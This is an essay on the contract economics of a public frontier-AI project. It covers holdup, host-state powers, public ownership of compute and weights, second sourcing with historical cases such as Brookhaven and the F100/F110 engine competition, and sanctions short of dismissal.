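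A public project should take the risk of hidden behaviour seriously, because it could not easily find every behaviour that a lab had trained into a model. That risk is a good reason to change suppliers or test models more thoroughly, but not to stop a defence contractor from using Claude in non-military work. A lab with many commercial customers would have the most to lose from such a ban.

So far there is little sign that the leading labs are avoiding government work. But the three labs that replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon gained business from its removal and had agreed, at least broadly, to the Pentagon's terms, so their conduct is weak evidence of what a lab would do if it expected to be the next target. The warnings come from companies with an interest in the outcome and from former officials making a prediction. If the effect is real, it may appear slowly, as higher prices and more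 cautious contracts.

A lab could also protect itself without refusing the work. It might offer the project last year's model or put its newest data centres in another country. The project would find this hard to detect, because it doesn't know what the lab could have offered.

Each of the formal safeguards has a drawback too. Spiller suggests that a firm may insist on a more detailed contract so that officials cannot reinterpret it to their advantage, but a contract for frontier AI would still be incomplete. Payment in advance protects the lab at the project's expense, and Spiller adds that it may even make government opportunism more likely. Finally, the state could make the specialised investments itself, which would leave the lab with less to lose.

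### Who would hold these powers in an international project

An international project would have members, a budget and a contract, but no territory or police. If it dismissed its lab and the lab refused to hand over records or leave a site, the project would have to turn to the courts and officials of the host state, the country where the lab and its computers are. Only that state could issue a compulsory order or exclude the lab from its domestic market.

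The host might help, especially if it also thought that the lab had behaved badly. It might equally side with the lab, which pays taxes, employs its citizens and perhaps supplies its armed forces. In Forethought's sketch, the United States would have enough votes to block a dismissal. A host with fewer votes could get much the same result by delaying enforcement. A lab that expected this protection would have little reason to fear the project, whatever the termination terms in its contract.

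The host could also use its powers against the other members. If they paid for a computing cluster in the United States, they would be in the position of Vernon's mining company, with their money sunk in a country whose government could change the terms. The United States might use compulsory orders to put its own military's work first. It might also use export controls to stop chips, weights or technical data from reaching a successor in another member country.

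Export controls could remove the project's alternative. In the invented example, an equal split puts the incumbent's price at 90 with a rival available and at 130 without one. If the only suitable rival were abroad and the host government refused the necessary licences, the project would have to bargain as if there were no rival. The incumbent could therefore gain 40 from a decision its own government made for other reasons.

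Members could ask the host to promise in the founding treaty to enforce a handover and to license transfers between members. They would still need a way to hold it to that promise, and arbitration as slow as Tucumán's would be useless in a field where the lead can change in weeks. Their own contributions might be a better guarantee, because a host that depended on them would have more reason to keep its word. Members could refuse to pay for the next generation of chips, and some control supplies that the host needs. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

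A project with many members might reassure the lab somewhat. Spiller argues that divided governments reassure investors because no single faction can easily change the rules, and a body that needs a two-thirds vote would likewise be slow to act against its contractor. But this would not protect the lab from what the host did alone, and a single government can act quickly, as when President Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic in a single afternoon.

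## Does public ownership of the site, computers and weights make replacement possible?

To replace a lab rather than just punish it, a project needs a successor that has something to work with. A project that owned the site, the computers and the weights could offer them to whichever lab it hired next. The US Department of Energy runs most of its national laboratories in roughly this way. In 1997 it dismissed the organisation that had operated one of them for 50 years, and ten months later a new operator was running the same site with largely the same staff.

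### What an owner can do that a customer cannot

In Hart's theory, an asset's owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, call these powers residual rights and use them to explain why a firm should not buy every supplier it depends on. They argue that the new owner cannot make a binding promise to leave the supplier's manager alone except when stepping in would help, because residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could spell out in advance. The manager therefore expects interference and puts less effort into the business.

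Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership solely as the right to keep other people from using an asset. An owner who is unhappy with a firm can dismiss its manager and keep its workers and equipment, whereas a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm.

In an invented example, a project and a lab use the same computing site, and each can prepare for the work in ways that no contract could specify. The project can spend 30 on training its staff and adapting its agencies' systems. The lab can spend 30 on methods that suit this site. Each investment adds 50 to the value of their joint work, so both are worth making. When the two sides later bargain, each gets what it could have had without the other, plus half of the extra value from working together.

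If the lab owns the site, it can find another customer and get the full 50 from its methods. The project has to share the benefit of its preparations with the lab, because they are worth nothing without the site. If the project owns the site, it can find another operator and keep the full 50 from its preparations, while the lab has to share the benefit of its methods.

| Owner of the site | Project's return on 30 | Lab's return on 30 | Who invests |
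|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 25 | 50 | Only the lab |
| Project | 50 | 25 | Only the project |

Neither arrangement produces both investments, so on this theory the better owner is the side whose investment matters more. The table assumes that the project can't use the lab's methods without the lab. If the lab documented them well enough for a successor to use them in full, its return under public ownership would fall from 25 to zero. Good documentation therefore makes a lab easier to replace, but it also gives the lab less reason to develop the methods.

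The project can avoid part of this loss. Hart points out that ownership distorts only the investments a contract cannot describe, because the parties can agree to pay for the rest directly. The project could pay for a set number of chips or engineers, but it could not easily write a contract for good judgement about which experiment to run next.

Who owns an asset also affects whether people who don't own it invest. Hart and Moore imagine a chef on a yacht who can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later split the 240 with both the skipper and the customer. The chef would receive only 80, and so does not learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef splits the 240 only with the customer, receives 120 and learns the cuisine. In an AI project, the chef might be a small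 firm that develops safety tests for the project's models. The firm would have more reason to develop them if it needed only the project's permission to run them, and not the lab's as well.

Two of Hart and Moore's other results limit what a project can expect from ownership. Assets that are useless apart, such as a yacht's hull and its galley, should have the same owner, since otherwise everyone has to bargain with two owners. And if everyone involved is indispensable, it makes no difference who owns the assets, so public ownership helps a project only if another lab could do the work.

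### How the Energy Department's laboratories work

At a government-owned, contractor-operated facility, the state owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a hired organisation employs the staff and runs the site. GAO's *Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts* (2016) traces the arrangement to the Manhattan Project. In the 2015 financial year, the Energy Department spent almost $19 billion through 22 of these contracts, nearly three-quarters of its total spending.

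Under federal purchasing rules, these contracts have features that make it easier to change operators. The operator must keep the work wholly or largely separate from any other business. The contract must also provide for an orderly transfer of staff and work if the operator changes. The government reimburses the operator's allowable costs and pays a fee, so the operator does not have to recover a large investment of its own.

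Grossman and Hart see no real difference between an employee and an outside contractor who uses only the buyer's tools. By that test, an organisation that operates a public laboratory resembles a hired manager more than an independent supplier.

### Brookhaven, 1997

In January 1997, staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, New York, found tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in the groundwater near a research reactor. The reactor's spent-fuel pool had probably been leaking for about 12 years. Associated Universities, a non-profit founded by nine universities, had run the laboratory since 1947.

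GAO's *Information on the Tritium Leak and Contractor Dismissal* (1997) concluded that the leak posed little threat to the public, but it caused an uproar because the laboratory had put off looking for it. In early 1994 an engineer proposed monitoring wells that would cost $15,000 to $30,000. Later that year, laboratory and department staff promised the county that the wells would be installed, but the laboratory did not install them until 1996 because managers considered other safety work more urgent.

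The department's lawyers said its main options were to hold a new competition before the contract expired in 1999, terminate the contract, or keep the operator and supervise it more closely. Federico Peña, who had been Secretary of Energy for less than two months, announced the termination on 1 May. The department ended the contract for "convenience", so it did not have to prove a breach. Officials feared that Associated Universities would challenge a dismissal for cause, since the department had rated the contractor's environmental and safety work "good" or "excellent" for years.

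Two weeks later the department marked the operator's 1996 performance down to "marginal". Bond (2018), in *The Fiftieth Anniversary of Brookhaven National Laboratory*, recalls that the department had originally graded that year's operations as excellent, whereas GAO attributes that grade to the operator's self-assessment. The department's investigators had strongly criticised the laboratory in a February report, but its formal ratings did not reflect this until after it had dismissed the operator. A public project that wants to be able to dismiss its lab for cause should keep its formal ratings frank.

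AIP's *Developments at Brookhaven National Laboratory* (1997) reported that the department chose a new operator in six months instead of the customary eighteen. The winner, a partnership led by the State University of New York at Stony Brook and the research organisation Battelle, received a five-year contract worth $2 billion. Associated Universities kept running the laboratory until the partnership took over on 1 March 1998.

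Peña told the senior scientists that he was dissatisfied with the management, not their work. He was doing what Hart and Moore say an owner can do, dismissing the manager and keeping everyone else. Brookhaven employed about 3,200 people, and the department said the new operator would keep almost all of them.

The staff still had a difficult year. Bond, a physicist who was interim director for most of it, writes that scientists in particular worried about their jobs and that some began to look elsewhere. Associated Universities could not guarantee the scientists' tenure after it left. When its president, who was then also running the laboratory, showed them a draft notice about this, several called for him to resign as director. Bond believes such worries distracted people and may have contributed to two minor radiation incidents in June.

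According to Bond, the department told the laboratory that the transition would cost roughly $10 million. That is about 2.4 per cent of the laboratory's 1996 budget of $410 million, though the estimate probably leaves out staff time lost to uncertainty and repeated investigations. A similar share of an AI site's annual budget would hardly deter a project from changing the site's operator. But ten months of distraction could matter much more in frontier AI than in long-term physics research.

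The dismissed operator was also unusually easy to work with during the handover. AIP (1997) noted that the operator's only other activity was managing a radio observatory for another government agency. Unlike a frontier lab, it had no commercial product to protect from its successor and no other use for Brookhaven's scientists.

### When the owner cannot judge the operator

The Energy Department owned Brookhaven throughout the 12 years of the leak. Department officials relied on the laboratory's own tests of the pool, which missed the leak four times because staff had measured evaporation badly. In a 1993 report, the department used the laboratory's data to state that the pool was not leaking, but admitted that there was no reliable way to tell. Department offices carried out 48 environmental, safety and health evaluations in three years without fully checking whether the laboratory was meeting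 the county's requirements.

This was partly habit. GAO's *Contract Reform Is Progressing, but Full Implementation Will Take Years* (1996) describes an unwritten policy of "least interference" that dated from the Second World War. The department trusted its operators, paid nearly all their costs and often did not know what work they were doing. In 1993 the Secretary of Energy told Congress that the department was not adequately in control of its contractors.

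Ownership did not make the department a tough negotiator either. In 1996 it stated that considering other contractors for three major laboratories would be unrealistic, then decided to extend the existing contracts before agreeing the terms. GAO thought this weakened the department's bargaining position. The department had the legal power to replace the operators, but it had told them it did not expect to use that power.

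The problem continued after the reforms of the 1990s. In 2012 the contractor designing a uranium-processing plant for the department concluded that the required equipment would not fit inside the building, and that fixing this would cost another $540 million. Officials said their own oversight of the project was one of the causes. GAO's 2016 report also found that the department still used its contractors' internal audits to supervise them.

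There may be few other organisations to turn to. At Brookhaven, one of the two teams preparing bids withdrew the day before the deadline. The department extended the deadline by two weeks so that one of that team's members could find a new partner, and it received two bids. In 2015 about half the department's spending on such contracts went to operators that had faced no competition or had made the only offer.

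The operator also makes most decisions while its contract lasts. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) note in *The Proper Scope of Government* that a company with the right to run a public prison for several years holds the residual rights during those years, even though the government owns the building.

Their model shows why this matters for quality that a contract cannot specify. Suppose a lab could save 10 by training its security staff less. Working out how to do so without breaking the contract would take effort worth 5, and the public would lose 8. A lab that can decide for itself gains 5 and reduces the training, although the lab and the public together are 3 worse off. If the lab needs the owner's approval, the two can share only the 2 that remains after subtracting the public's loss from the saving. The lab would get 1 at most, which is less than the 5 its effort is worth, so it does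 not make the effort.

Requiring approval also reduces the reward for good ideas. Suppose the lab could devise a safer training method worth 12 to the project, again for effort worth 5. If the lab controls the site, it can refuse to use the method until the project pays. It would get half the value, or 6, which is enough to justify the effort. If the project controls the site and could get half of the method's value without the lab, the two sides bargain only over the other half. The lab would then get 3, so it does not develop the method. Hart and colleagues conclude that the case for public control is stronger where cost-cutting does more damage to quality, and weaker where innovation matters more. Both considerations matter a great deal in frontier AI, so this conclusion does not clearly favor public or private control there.

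Reimbursing costs removes much of the temptation to cut corners for profit, but an operator can still neglect safety because it cares more about other goals. Brookhaven's managers did not profit from postponing the wells. The department gave them little reason to hurry, since only 7.5 per cent of its 1996 scoring criteria concerned the environment, safety and health. An AI project that judged its lab mainly on model capability could expect similar neglect.

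GAO warned that dismissing Brookhaven's operator would not fix the Energy Department's own confused lines of responsibility. A public AI project would need engineers and evaluators who could independently test the private lab's claims, regardless of who owned the site.

### What public title would change for an AI project

Owning the computing cluster would help a project most when it changed labs. The project could bar the old lab and admit the new one without waiting a year or two for power and chips, or negotiating with a cloud company. It should avoid a design that only one lab can use efficiently. It would also have to keep buying computers, because a cluster that is excellent today may be inadequate for the model after next.

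**Weights.** With a copy of the weights, the project could keep running the current model, and a successor could study or adapt it. But the right to exclude others is weaker for a file than for a physical asset such as a yacht. A departing lab may keep a copy and go on using it, unless the weights have never left a site that the project controls. If the lab builds the project's model by tuning one of its own commercial models, handing over the result also means handing over most of the commercial model. Training a new model from scratch at the public site would avoid this but cost far more.

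To replace the lab in the middle of a training run, a public project would need the computers, the partly trained weights and the training code. If it lacked any one of them, it would still have to bargain with the old lab. The code matters less between models, when a rival lab could bring its own.

**Staff.** Under public ownership, researchers could still leave and take their unwritten know-how with them. Brookhaven's scientists stayed partly because their work and the large machines were there. A frontier lab's researchers could return to its commercial projects, and they may also own shares in the lab. A project could copy the Energy Department's rule and require the lab to set up a separate company whose staff worked only at the public site, so that a successor could take over the whole company. But the lab would then have a reason to keep its best people out of that company.

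The earlier invented example gives a rough idea of the effect on price. Suppose public title reduces the combined cost of switching and delay from 45 to 15, and a lab that leaves without the computers could earn only 10 elsewhere instead of 20. If the two sides split the gain equally, the price falls from 100 to 80.

However, the lab now makes a profit of only 20 from the project and would recover half of that after a dismissal. It would therefore refuse an unpaid safety measure that cost more than 10, whereas before it would have accepted one that cost up to 20. Public ownership makes the threat of dismissal more credible, but dismissal would hurt the lab less because it earns less from the contract. The project could spend the 20 it saves on the safety work, if it can check that the lab does it.

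### Why a leading lab might refuse

The organisations that run the Energy Department's research laboratories are mostly universities and non-profits, which do not compete with the next operator for customers. A frontier lab would compete with its replacement, so it might refuse to hand over its training code. Public ownership would also take away the lab's right to decide whatever the contract left open, including whether to allow doubtful uses of the model. Anthropic chose to lose its Pentagon contract over that right, so a lab with similar convictions would probably want its limits written into the contract before accepting public ownership.

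The terms could also appeal more to weaker labs than to the leader. A lab that had fallen behind would have fewer valuable methods to expose and would need public money and computers more. A project on the scale Belfield describes might still attract the leader, since few other customers could offer it so much computing power.

As a compromise, the lab could keep the methods it brought, while the project owned whatever it paid the lab to create. The lab could license its older code to the project during the contract, but a successor would then inherit new code that might not work without the older code. To get a leading lab on acceptable terms, a project may have to settle for owning the computers and a copy of the weights, and rely on the next lab to bring its own methods.

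## Does keeping a second contractor make the threat credible?

If a project expects its next lab to bring its own methods, that lab must be ready when the project dismisses the first. The project can pay for this in advance by keeping a second source, which is another contractor able to do the same work. The US Air Force did this with fighter engines in the 1980s and got better engines and better terms. NASA tried it with crew capsules, but its second capsule was not ready when President Trump threatened the maker of the first.

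### What a second source is worth

In the invented example, switching and delay would cost the project 45, so the incumbent can charge up to 120, and an equal split gives a price of 90. Suppose a second lab already has its security clearances, a working copy of the project's software and a reserved share of suitable computers. Suppose also that this cuts the cost of switching and delay to 10. Switching would then leave the project with 190 − 65 − 10 = 115. The incumbent could charge at most 85, which would also leave the project with 200 − 85 = 115. The two sides would gain only 140 − 115 = 25 by staying together, so splitting that gain equally gives a price of 72.5.

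Keeping the second lab ready saves the project 17.5, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. If the incumbent would otherwise charge the full ceiling, the project saves 35.

These figures leave out the second contractor's value as insurance against the incumbent failing. If the incumbent failed, the project would have to switch whatever the price, and having a second contractor would save it 35. If the chance of such a failure is one in five, the expected benefit rises from 17.5 to 21.

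A second source also limits how far the incumbent can lower its standards without risking dismissal. At a price of 72.5, the incumbent can drop safety work worth less than 12.5 to the project, compared with 30 at a price of 90.

But, as with public ownership, the lab loses less from dismissal when its contract is less profitable. For a lab that could earn 20 elsewhere, the equal-split price falls from 100 to 82.5 and its profit from 40 to 22.5. Losing the contract would then cost it only 2.5, so it would refuse an unpaid safety measure costing 3.

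### What the models add

Economists studied second sourcing in the late 1980s, when the Pentagon was using it widely, and their results were mixed. Riordan and Sappington (1989), in *Second Sourcing*, modelled a weapons purchase in several stages and found that a second producer is often of limited value and in many cases leaves society worse off than a single supplier would. One plausible reason is that a developer gains less from a good design if it expects to share the production. Each producer also gets less practice when two divide the work, so costs fall more slowly.

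*Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) reaches a more favourable result. In its model, only the developer knows its costs. The developer makes the first units under a contract, then bids against a second source for the rest. It would like to exaggerate its costs. But under the contracts that are cheapest for the government, a developer that reports high costs loses the production altogether, and the government turns to an alternative system that costs even more. This gives a developer with low costs a reason to admit it. But when costs really are high, the government ends up with the more expensive alternative. An AI project might use an existing open-weight model as its alternative, and stop work on a new model if the lab's price was too high.

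A second supplier can also help the buyer judge what the work ought to cost. *Managing Supplier Switching* (Demski, Sappington and Spiller, 1987) assumes that the two firms' costs tend to move together, so the newcomer's costs reveal something about the incumbent's. It finds that replacing the incumbent can be the best policy even when the buyer knows that the newcomer's costs are higher. Comparing suppliers could also help officials with safety work that they struggle to judge. If one lab insists that a set of tests takes six months and another completes a similar set in two, officials can ask the first lab to explain the difference.

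Sometimes the supplier itself gains from inviting a rival. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, consider a monopolist whose customers must spend money before they can use its product. Customers who expect it to raise the price afterwards may not buy. If these setup costs are large, the monopolist can earn more by committing to later competition.

Suppose a public project must spend 90 adapting its agencies' systems before it can use a lab's work. If it expects to pay the lab 120 afterwards, it will be left with 80, which does not cover the 90, so it should not begin. If the lab has helped a rival become a second source, the price cannot exceed 85. The project is then left with at least 115, so it signs the contract, and the lab can earn up to 25 instead of nothing. A leading lab might therefore accept a second source before the award, when it still needs to win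 the project's trust, but it would have much less reason to agree later.

### The engine competition

The Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters originally used Pratt & Whitney's F100 engine. After the engine entered service in 1974, it sometimes stalled so badly that pilots had to shut it down and restart it in flight, which was especially dangerous in the single-engine F-16. It also wore out quickly. According to Camm's RAND case study, *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, the Air Force and Pratt could not agree on who should pay to fix these problems.

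General Electric had lost the competitions to supply engines for these aircraft and for the Navy's F-14. In 1975 it built a demonstration engine with its own money, hoping to get back into the market. The Air Force saw the engine as a possible replacement for the F100 and a way to put pressure on Pratt, and paid for limited development from 1979 and full development from 1982.

Pratt fought the plan but also improved its own terms. In December 1982 it offered a fixed-price deal with warranties that it had refused a few years earlier. General Electric had not yet sold the Air Force any of the new engines, so the prospect of competition was probably enough to change Pratt's conduct. Pratt's commercial sales had also been disappointing, which would have made it more eager to keep its military business.

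The Air Force went ahead with the competition and divided the first order between the two companies. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that dividing the order cost more than giving all of it to either company. The two offers were comparable for the whole order, but General Electric's was better for a divided one, mainly because of its warranty. The Air Force accepted the extra cost because it expected savings in later rounds, more responsive contractors and some protection if one factory stopped working. GAO judged the decision reasonable.

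The Air Force then decided each year how to divide its orders. The first four rows below come from the Los Angeles Times' *Pratt & Whitney No. 1 in Air Force Engine Orders*. The last is calculated from the 138 Pratt and 93 General Electric engines reported in the Los Angeles Times' *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business*.

| Fiscal year | General Electric | Pratt & Whitney |
|---|---|---|
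| 1985 | 75% | 25% |
| 1986 | 54% | 46% |
| 1987 | 56% | 44% |
| 1988 | 45% | 55% |
| 1990 | 40% | 60% |

The annual contests continued until 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). Camm argues that a single supplier could have used any surprise to renegotiate its agreement on better terms. With two suppliers, each knew that the Air Force could credibly threaten to respond by favouring the other in later orders. Both factories were already making engines, so the Air Force could carry out this threat without losing its supply of engines or dismissing either supplier.

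Estimates of the savings vary. Sullivan (2007), in *Defense Acquisitions*, told Congress on GAO's behalf that in the first four years the Air Force saved nearly 30 per cent on buying the engines, about 16 per cent on running them and about 21 per cent overall. These figures compare costs with an earlier forecast, so they overstate the savings if the forecast was too high. At the same hearing, Woolsey (2007), in *Institute for Defense Analyses Cost Estimate for the Joint Strike Fighter Engine*, estimated savings of 11 to 18 per cent of purchase costs for this competition and a smaller one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an "Engine War"* (2009) explains that the Air Force mainly wanted more reliable engines, which it got, rather than savings.

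The Air Force received its first General Electric engines in 1986, seven years after it first funded the engine, even though both companies were adapting existing engines and an experienced government engine office supervised them. A project that waits for a dispute before it looks for a second source may therefore be too late.

The Pentagon later gave up a similar plan for the F-35 fighter, largely because of the cost. Sullivan estimated that a second engine would cost an extra $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, which the government would recover if competition cut costs by 10.3 to 12.3 per cent. Woolsey put the extra cost at $8.8 billion. To recover that from purchases alone, the government would need competition to cut prices by 40 per cent, which he considered implausible. If the companies also competed over maintenance and support, savings of 18 per cent would be enough.

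The estimates are in different years' dollars and cover different costs. Woolsey counted the added cost of repairing and improving two kinds of engine, whereas Sullivan assumed no extra cost for maintaining aircraft in service. An AI project could make a similar mistake if it budgeted for a second lab's development work but left out the cost of testing, securing and updating a second model for years.

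From late 2005, the Pentagon tried to stop funding the F-35's second engine, but Congress kept restoring the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine* reported that Congress had provided about $2.5 billion and that finishing development would cost another $900 million. The Pentagon cancelled the engine in 2011. Pratt, which made the F-35's main engine, opposed the spending throughout. An incumbent lab could likewise find it easier to lobby against its rival's budget than to improve its own work.

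### NASA's second capsule

NASA always wanted two American companies that could carry astronauts to and from orbit, and it paid SpaceX and Boeing billions of dollars after the space shuttle retired. SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing's Starliner capsule took two test pilots to the International Space Station in 2024, but it had so many problems that they came home with SpaceX nine months later (Fortune, *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission*, 2026).

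NASA therefore had no American capsule other than SpaceX's Dragon ready to carry crews in June 2025. That made Elon Musk's threat to decommission Dragon a powerful response to Trump's threat against the company's contracts.

The review that followed found that the government could not do without most of those contracts. Reuters, in a report carried by GDN Online, put SpaceX's federal contracts at about $22 billion. Its sources described the review as preparation for possible retaliation, whereas *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* described the aim as finding waste. A working Starliner would have given NASA another way to carry its crews, but the government also relied on SpaceX to launch satellites and provide satellite internet.

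More than a year later, Starliner was still not ready. In September 2026 NASA announced that further safety changes would keep astronauts off it until 2028. It also said the upgrades and the certification of a new rocket would cost the agency another $359 million. The next flight, without a crew, was due by December, but *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gave the date as January 2027. The space station is due to come down by 2031.

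NASA has a good reason to persist because SpaceX plans to retire Dragon within a few years in favour of Starship, which is far too big to dock with the station. A second source can protect a buyer when the first supplier loses interest in the work. An AI lab might also lose interest in a public project if its commercial business became much more profitable.

But NASA now depends on Boeing as well, because no other company could quickly become a second supplier. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had always been committed to finishing the work with Boeing. NASA is in a similar position to the bank that lends again to save a poor investment. Boeing may have less reason to hurry if it believes NASA will not give up on it.

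In the invented example, a second lab that is not ready leaves the ceiling at 120, however much the project has spent on it. If the lab has a 50% chance of being ready when needed, and the incumbent can see whether it is ready, the average saving falls from 17.5 to 8.75. The project should therefore give its second lab regular work that officials can inspect. The Air Force had such evidence about both engine makers every year, whereas NASA was waiting for a new design to pass its tests.

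### How a project could use more than one lab

Since it dropped Anthropic, the Pentagon has moved to several AI suppliers because it found that it relied too heavily on one model. In April, Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and investors were suddenly calling small defence companies such as EdgeRunner AI and the 19-person Smack Technologies. The report relies on companies that hoped to win the work. A firm of 19 people also could not replace a frontier lab as a developer. But the Pentagon can still benefit from having more suppliers of finished tools, because it can test several at modest cost.

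A project that pays for development has at least three ways to keep an alternative, with very different costs.

| Design | What the project pays for | What a successor would already have | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full development efforts | Two research staffs and two large training runs | Its own model, staff and computers | Nearly twice the cost, or two smaller models |
| A lead lab and a shadow team | A small second staff that works with the lead lab's code and weights | Experience of running the project's model | May be too small to build the next model |
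| Competition at each generation | Bids, trial models and security vetting | Its own commercial model and methods | Little help in the middle of a training run |

**Two full efforts** would give the strongest protection but cost far more than they saved on price. In the example, the rival charges 65 for the whole job, and even with insurance the expected benefit is only 21. The Air Force did not face this problem because it planned to buy almost 1,800 engines between 1985 and 1990, and each engine from General Electric was one fewer to buy from Pratt. An AI project can copy a trained model as often as it likes, so a second model of the same kind adds much less. If a training run needs the five gigawatts that Belfield expects, two simultaneous runs would need ten, or each lab would get only half the power it needs.

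The expense could still be worthwhile if the labs tried different methods and the project badly needed one of them to succeed. Otherwise, the project would do better to divide work that is easier to split, such as running finished models, testing them and building tools for government agencies.

**A shadow team** would cost much less. Its members would follow the lead lab's work, run its model regularly and practise restarting a training run from a saved copy. The Navy once had a similar arrangement for the F404 engine, which Pratt built to General Electric's design. Officials told GAO that this made the contractors somewhat more responsive, but was not the best kind of competition because nobody offered a rival design. A shadow team could likewise keep an existing model going without being able to produce a better one. Suppose it cut the cost of switching and delay from 45 to 25, rather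 than to 10. With an equal split, the project would save 10, half of the reduction, so the team would be worth funding only if it cost less than that.

The lead lab would object if the team belonged to a commercial competitor, because the competitor would learn the lab's methods. A university, a non-profit or the project itself could run the team instead, though each might struggle to hire people good enough to take over the lab's work.

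**Competition at each generation** makes use of research that rival labs are already doing for their own customers, much as the Air Force benefited from the engine General Electric had built with its own money. The project would pay for serious bids and vet the losing labs' staff in advance. But repeated wins can put one lab so far ahead that the others stop trying. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* offers some support for giving the losers part of the work. It found that dividing orders between suppliers can sometimes lower the buyer's expected cost when firms learn by producing and entry is costly.

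Most projects would probably get the best value by holding a competition for each model generation and keeping a small shadow team to cover the months when a training run is under way. The competition would keep other developers interested, and the team could maintain the existing model while one of those developers prepared to take over.

### Secrets, collusion and safety

Each additional lab adds people who could leak or steal the project's secrets. If each of two labs had a 2 per cent chance of losing the same weights in a year, the chance that at least one would lose them would be nearly 4 per cent. Labs that built separate models would not expose each other's weights, but a thief would have two targets, and either model might be dangerous if stolen. A shadow team could reduce the risk by working only on computers at the project's own site.

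Two suppliers may also find it more profitable to cooperate than to compete. Burnett and Kovacic, in *Reform of United States Weapons Acquisition Policy*, note that the Pentagon's competitions of the 1980s could at best produce the rivalry of a market with two or a few sellers. They mention early reports that some contractors had responded by rigging their bids. In the example, if the second lab agreed to ask for 100 instead of 65, the incumbent's ceiling would rise from 85 back to 120, and the project would be paying for a second source without lowering the ceiling.

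A guaranteed share of the work makes bidding high more tempting, because a supplier that loses still gets something. *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* reports the theoretical prediction that splitting production gives two bidders strong incentives to collude, unless they are unsure of each other's costs, as they may be early in the production of a sophisticated technology. Frontier labs are probably unsure of each other's costs, since their methods are secret and change quickly. The project could also refuse to guarantee the loser a share, but it would then risk losing its second source.

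Rivalry might also weaken safety. A lab that fears losing the next generation to its competitor may rush its tests or take risks to produce a more capable model. The engine competition had the opposite effect because the Air Force demanded reliability and made both companies offer warranties. Many participants told Camm that the warranties were the key to the competition's success because they forced each company to reveal how well it expected its engine to perform. They did not think the warranties had changed the designs.

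An AI project could similarly make part of a lab's payment depend on how often its model failed. Engines stall and wear out often enough for a buyer to count the failures, but an AI system's worst failures might be rare and irreversible. A careless lab could win several competitions before anything went wrong. The project would therefore need a minimum safety standard that every lab had to meet, however well its model performed elsewhere.

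The project could also pay each lab to look for faults in the other's model. A competitor has the skill and a strong incentive to find them, but it has an equally strong incentive to exaggerate, so the project would need its own evaluators to check the results.

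## Which lesser sanctions remain when termination is too costly?

Even a project that could replace its lab would not want to do so over one set of skipped safety tests. In the invented example, at a price of 90, a dismissal would cost the project 30 and the lab 30. Suppose skipping the tests would save the lab 4 and leave the project 6 worse off. The project would lose more by dismissing the lab than by overlooking the lapse, so the lab might put the chance of dismissal at one in twenty. Its expected loss would then be 1.5, less than the 4 it would save, so it skips the tests.

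Now suppose the project can deduct 5 from the lab's fee, and the lab expects it to do so nine times out of ten. The expected loss is 4.5, so the lab runs the tests. The smaller penalty deters more because the project keeps both the money and the contractor when it imposes the deduction, and so has little reason to hold back.

Masten describes an agreement under which IBM sold personal computers through independent dealers in the 1980s and banned them from selling to unauthorised dealers. If a dealer broke the rules, IBM could ask it to comply and then terminate the agreement, but had no smaller penalty. IBM's own investigation found that about 30 per cent of its 2,200 dealers, including all the largest, knowingly made forbidden sales. They evidently did not expect IBM to drop them. IBM may have tolerated some of these sales because a rule that many dealers broke also gave it grounds to terminate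 those it disliked for other reasons.

A public project can choose from at least four sanctions short of dismissal, without using the coercive powers of a state.

| Sanction | Cost to the project | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold part of the fee | Little, unless the lab becomes less cooperative | The money withheld |
| Refuse an extra contract year | An earlier recompetition | A year's profit, and perhaps the contract |
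| Move part of the work | Switching costs for that part | The profit on that part |
| Remove a manager | Disruption, and perhaps resignations | Embarrassment and disruption, but little money |

### Withholding the fee

The US Energy Department reimburses its laboratory operators' costs and pays many of them a fee that depends on an annual evaluation, so an operator that loses its fee can still pay its staff. GAO's *Performance Evaluations Could Better Assess Management and Operating Contractor Costs* (2019) examined 239 of these evaluations from 2006 to 2016. The median contractor received 94 per cent of the available performance fee, and the average contractor 90 per cent. At 17 of the 24 sites, every year's payment matched a rating of "Excellent" or "Very Good".

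GAO highlighted three occasions on which an operator received half or less because of accidents or security failures:

- **Lawrence Livermore, 2008.** The operator of this nuclear weapons laboratory received $15.8 million of $31.9 million after a simulated attack and inspection exposed weak protection of the site and its secrets. It also kept a fixed fee of $21.9 million.
- **Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, 2014.** The operator of this underground nuclear waste store in New Mexico received 6.9 per cent of its fee after a truck fire and, separately, the explosion of a waste drum.
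- **Los Alamos, 2014.** This laboratory had packed the drum improperly. Its operator lost its whole performance fee and most of its fixed fee, keeping about $6.3 million of a possible $63.4 million.

The two operators involved in the explosion together lost about $65 million, while the recovery was expected to cost taxpayers more than $600 million. An operator that cared only about its fee would therefore have done too little to prevent the accident. The gap could be far wider for an AI lab, because no plausible fee would match the damage from stolen weights.

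Officials also made smaller deductions, starting at $10,000 and mostly below $1 million. The operator of Idaho National Laboratory lost money this way in 7 of the 11 years. Small penalties are evidently credible. They did not stop new incidents at Idaho, but nobody knows how many more there would have been without them.

### Good performance or reluctance to punish?

High payments could mean that the operators performed well. They had usually won or kept their contracts because of their scientific work, which generally scored higher than their administration. Officials were also sometimes willing to punish operators, and imposed heavy penalties after the worst accidents.

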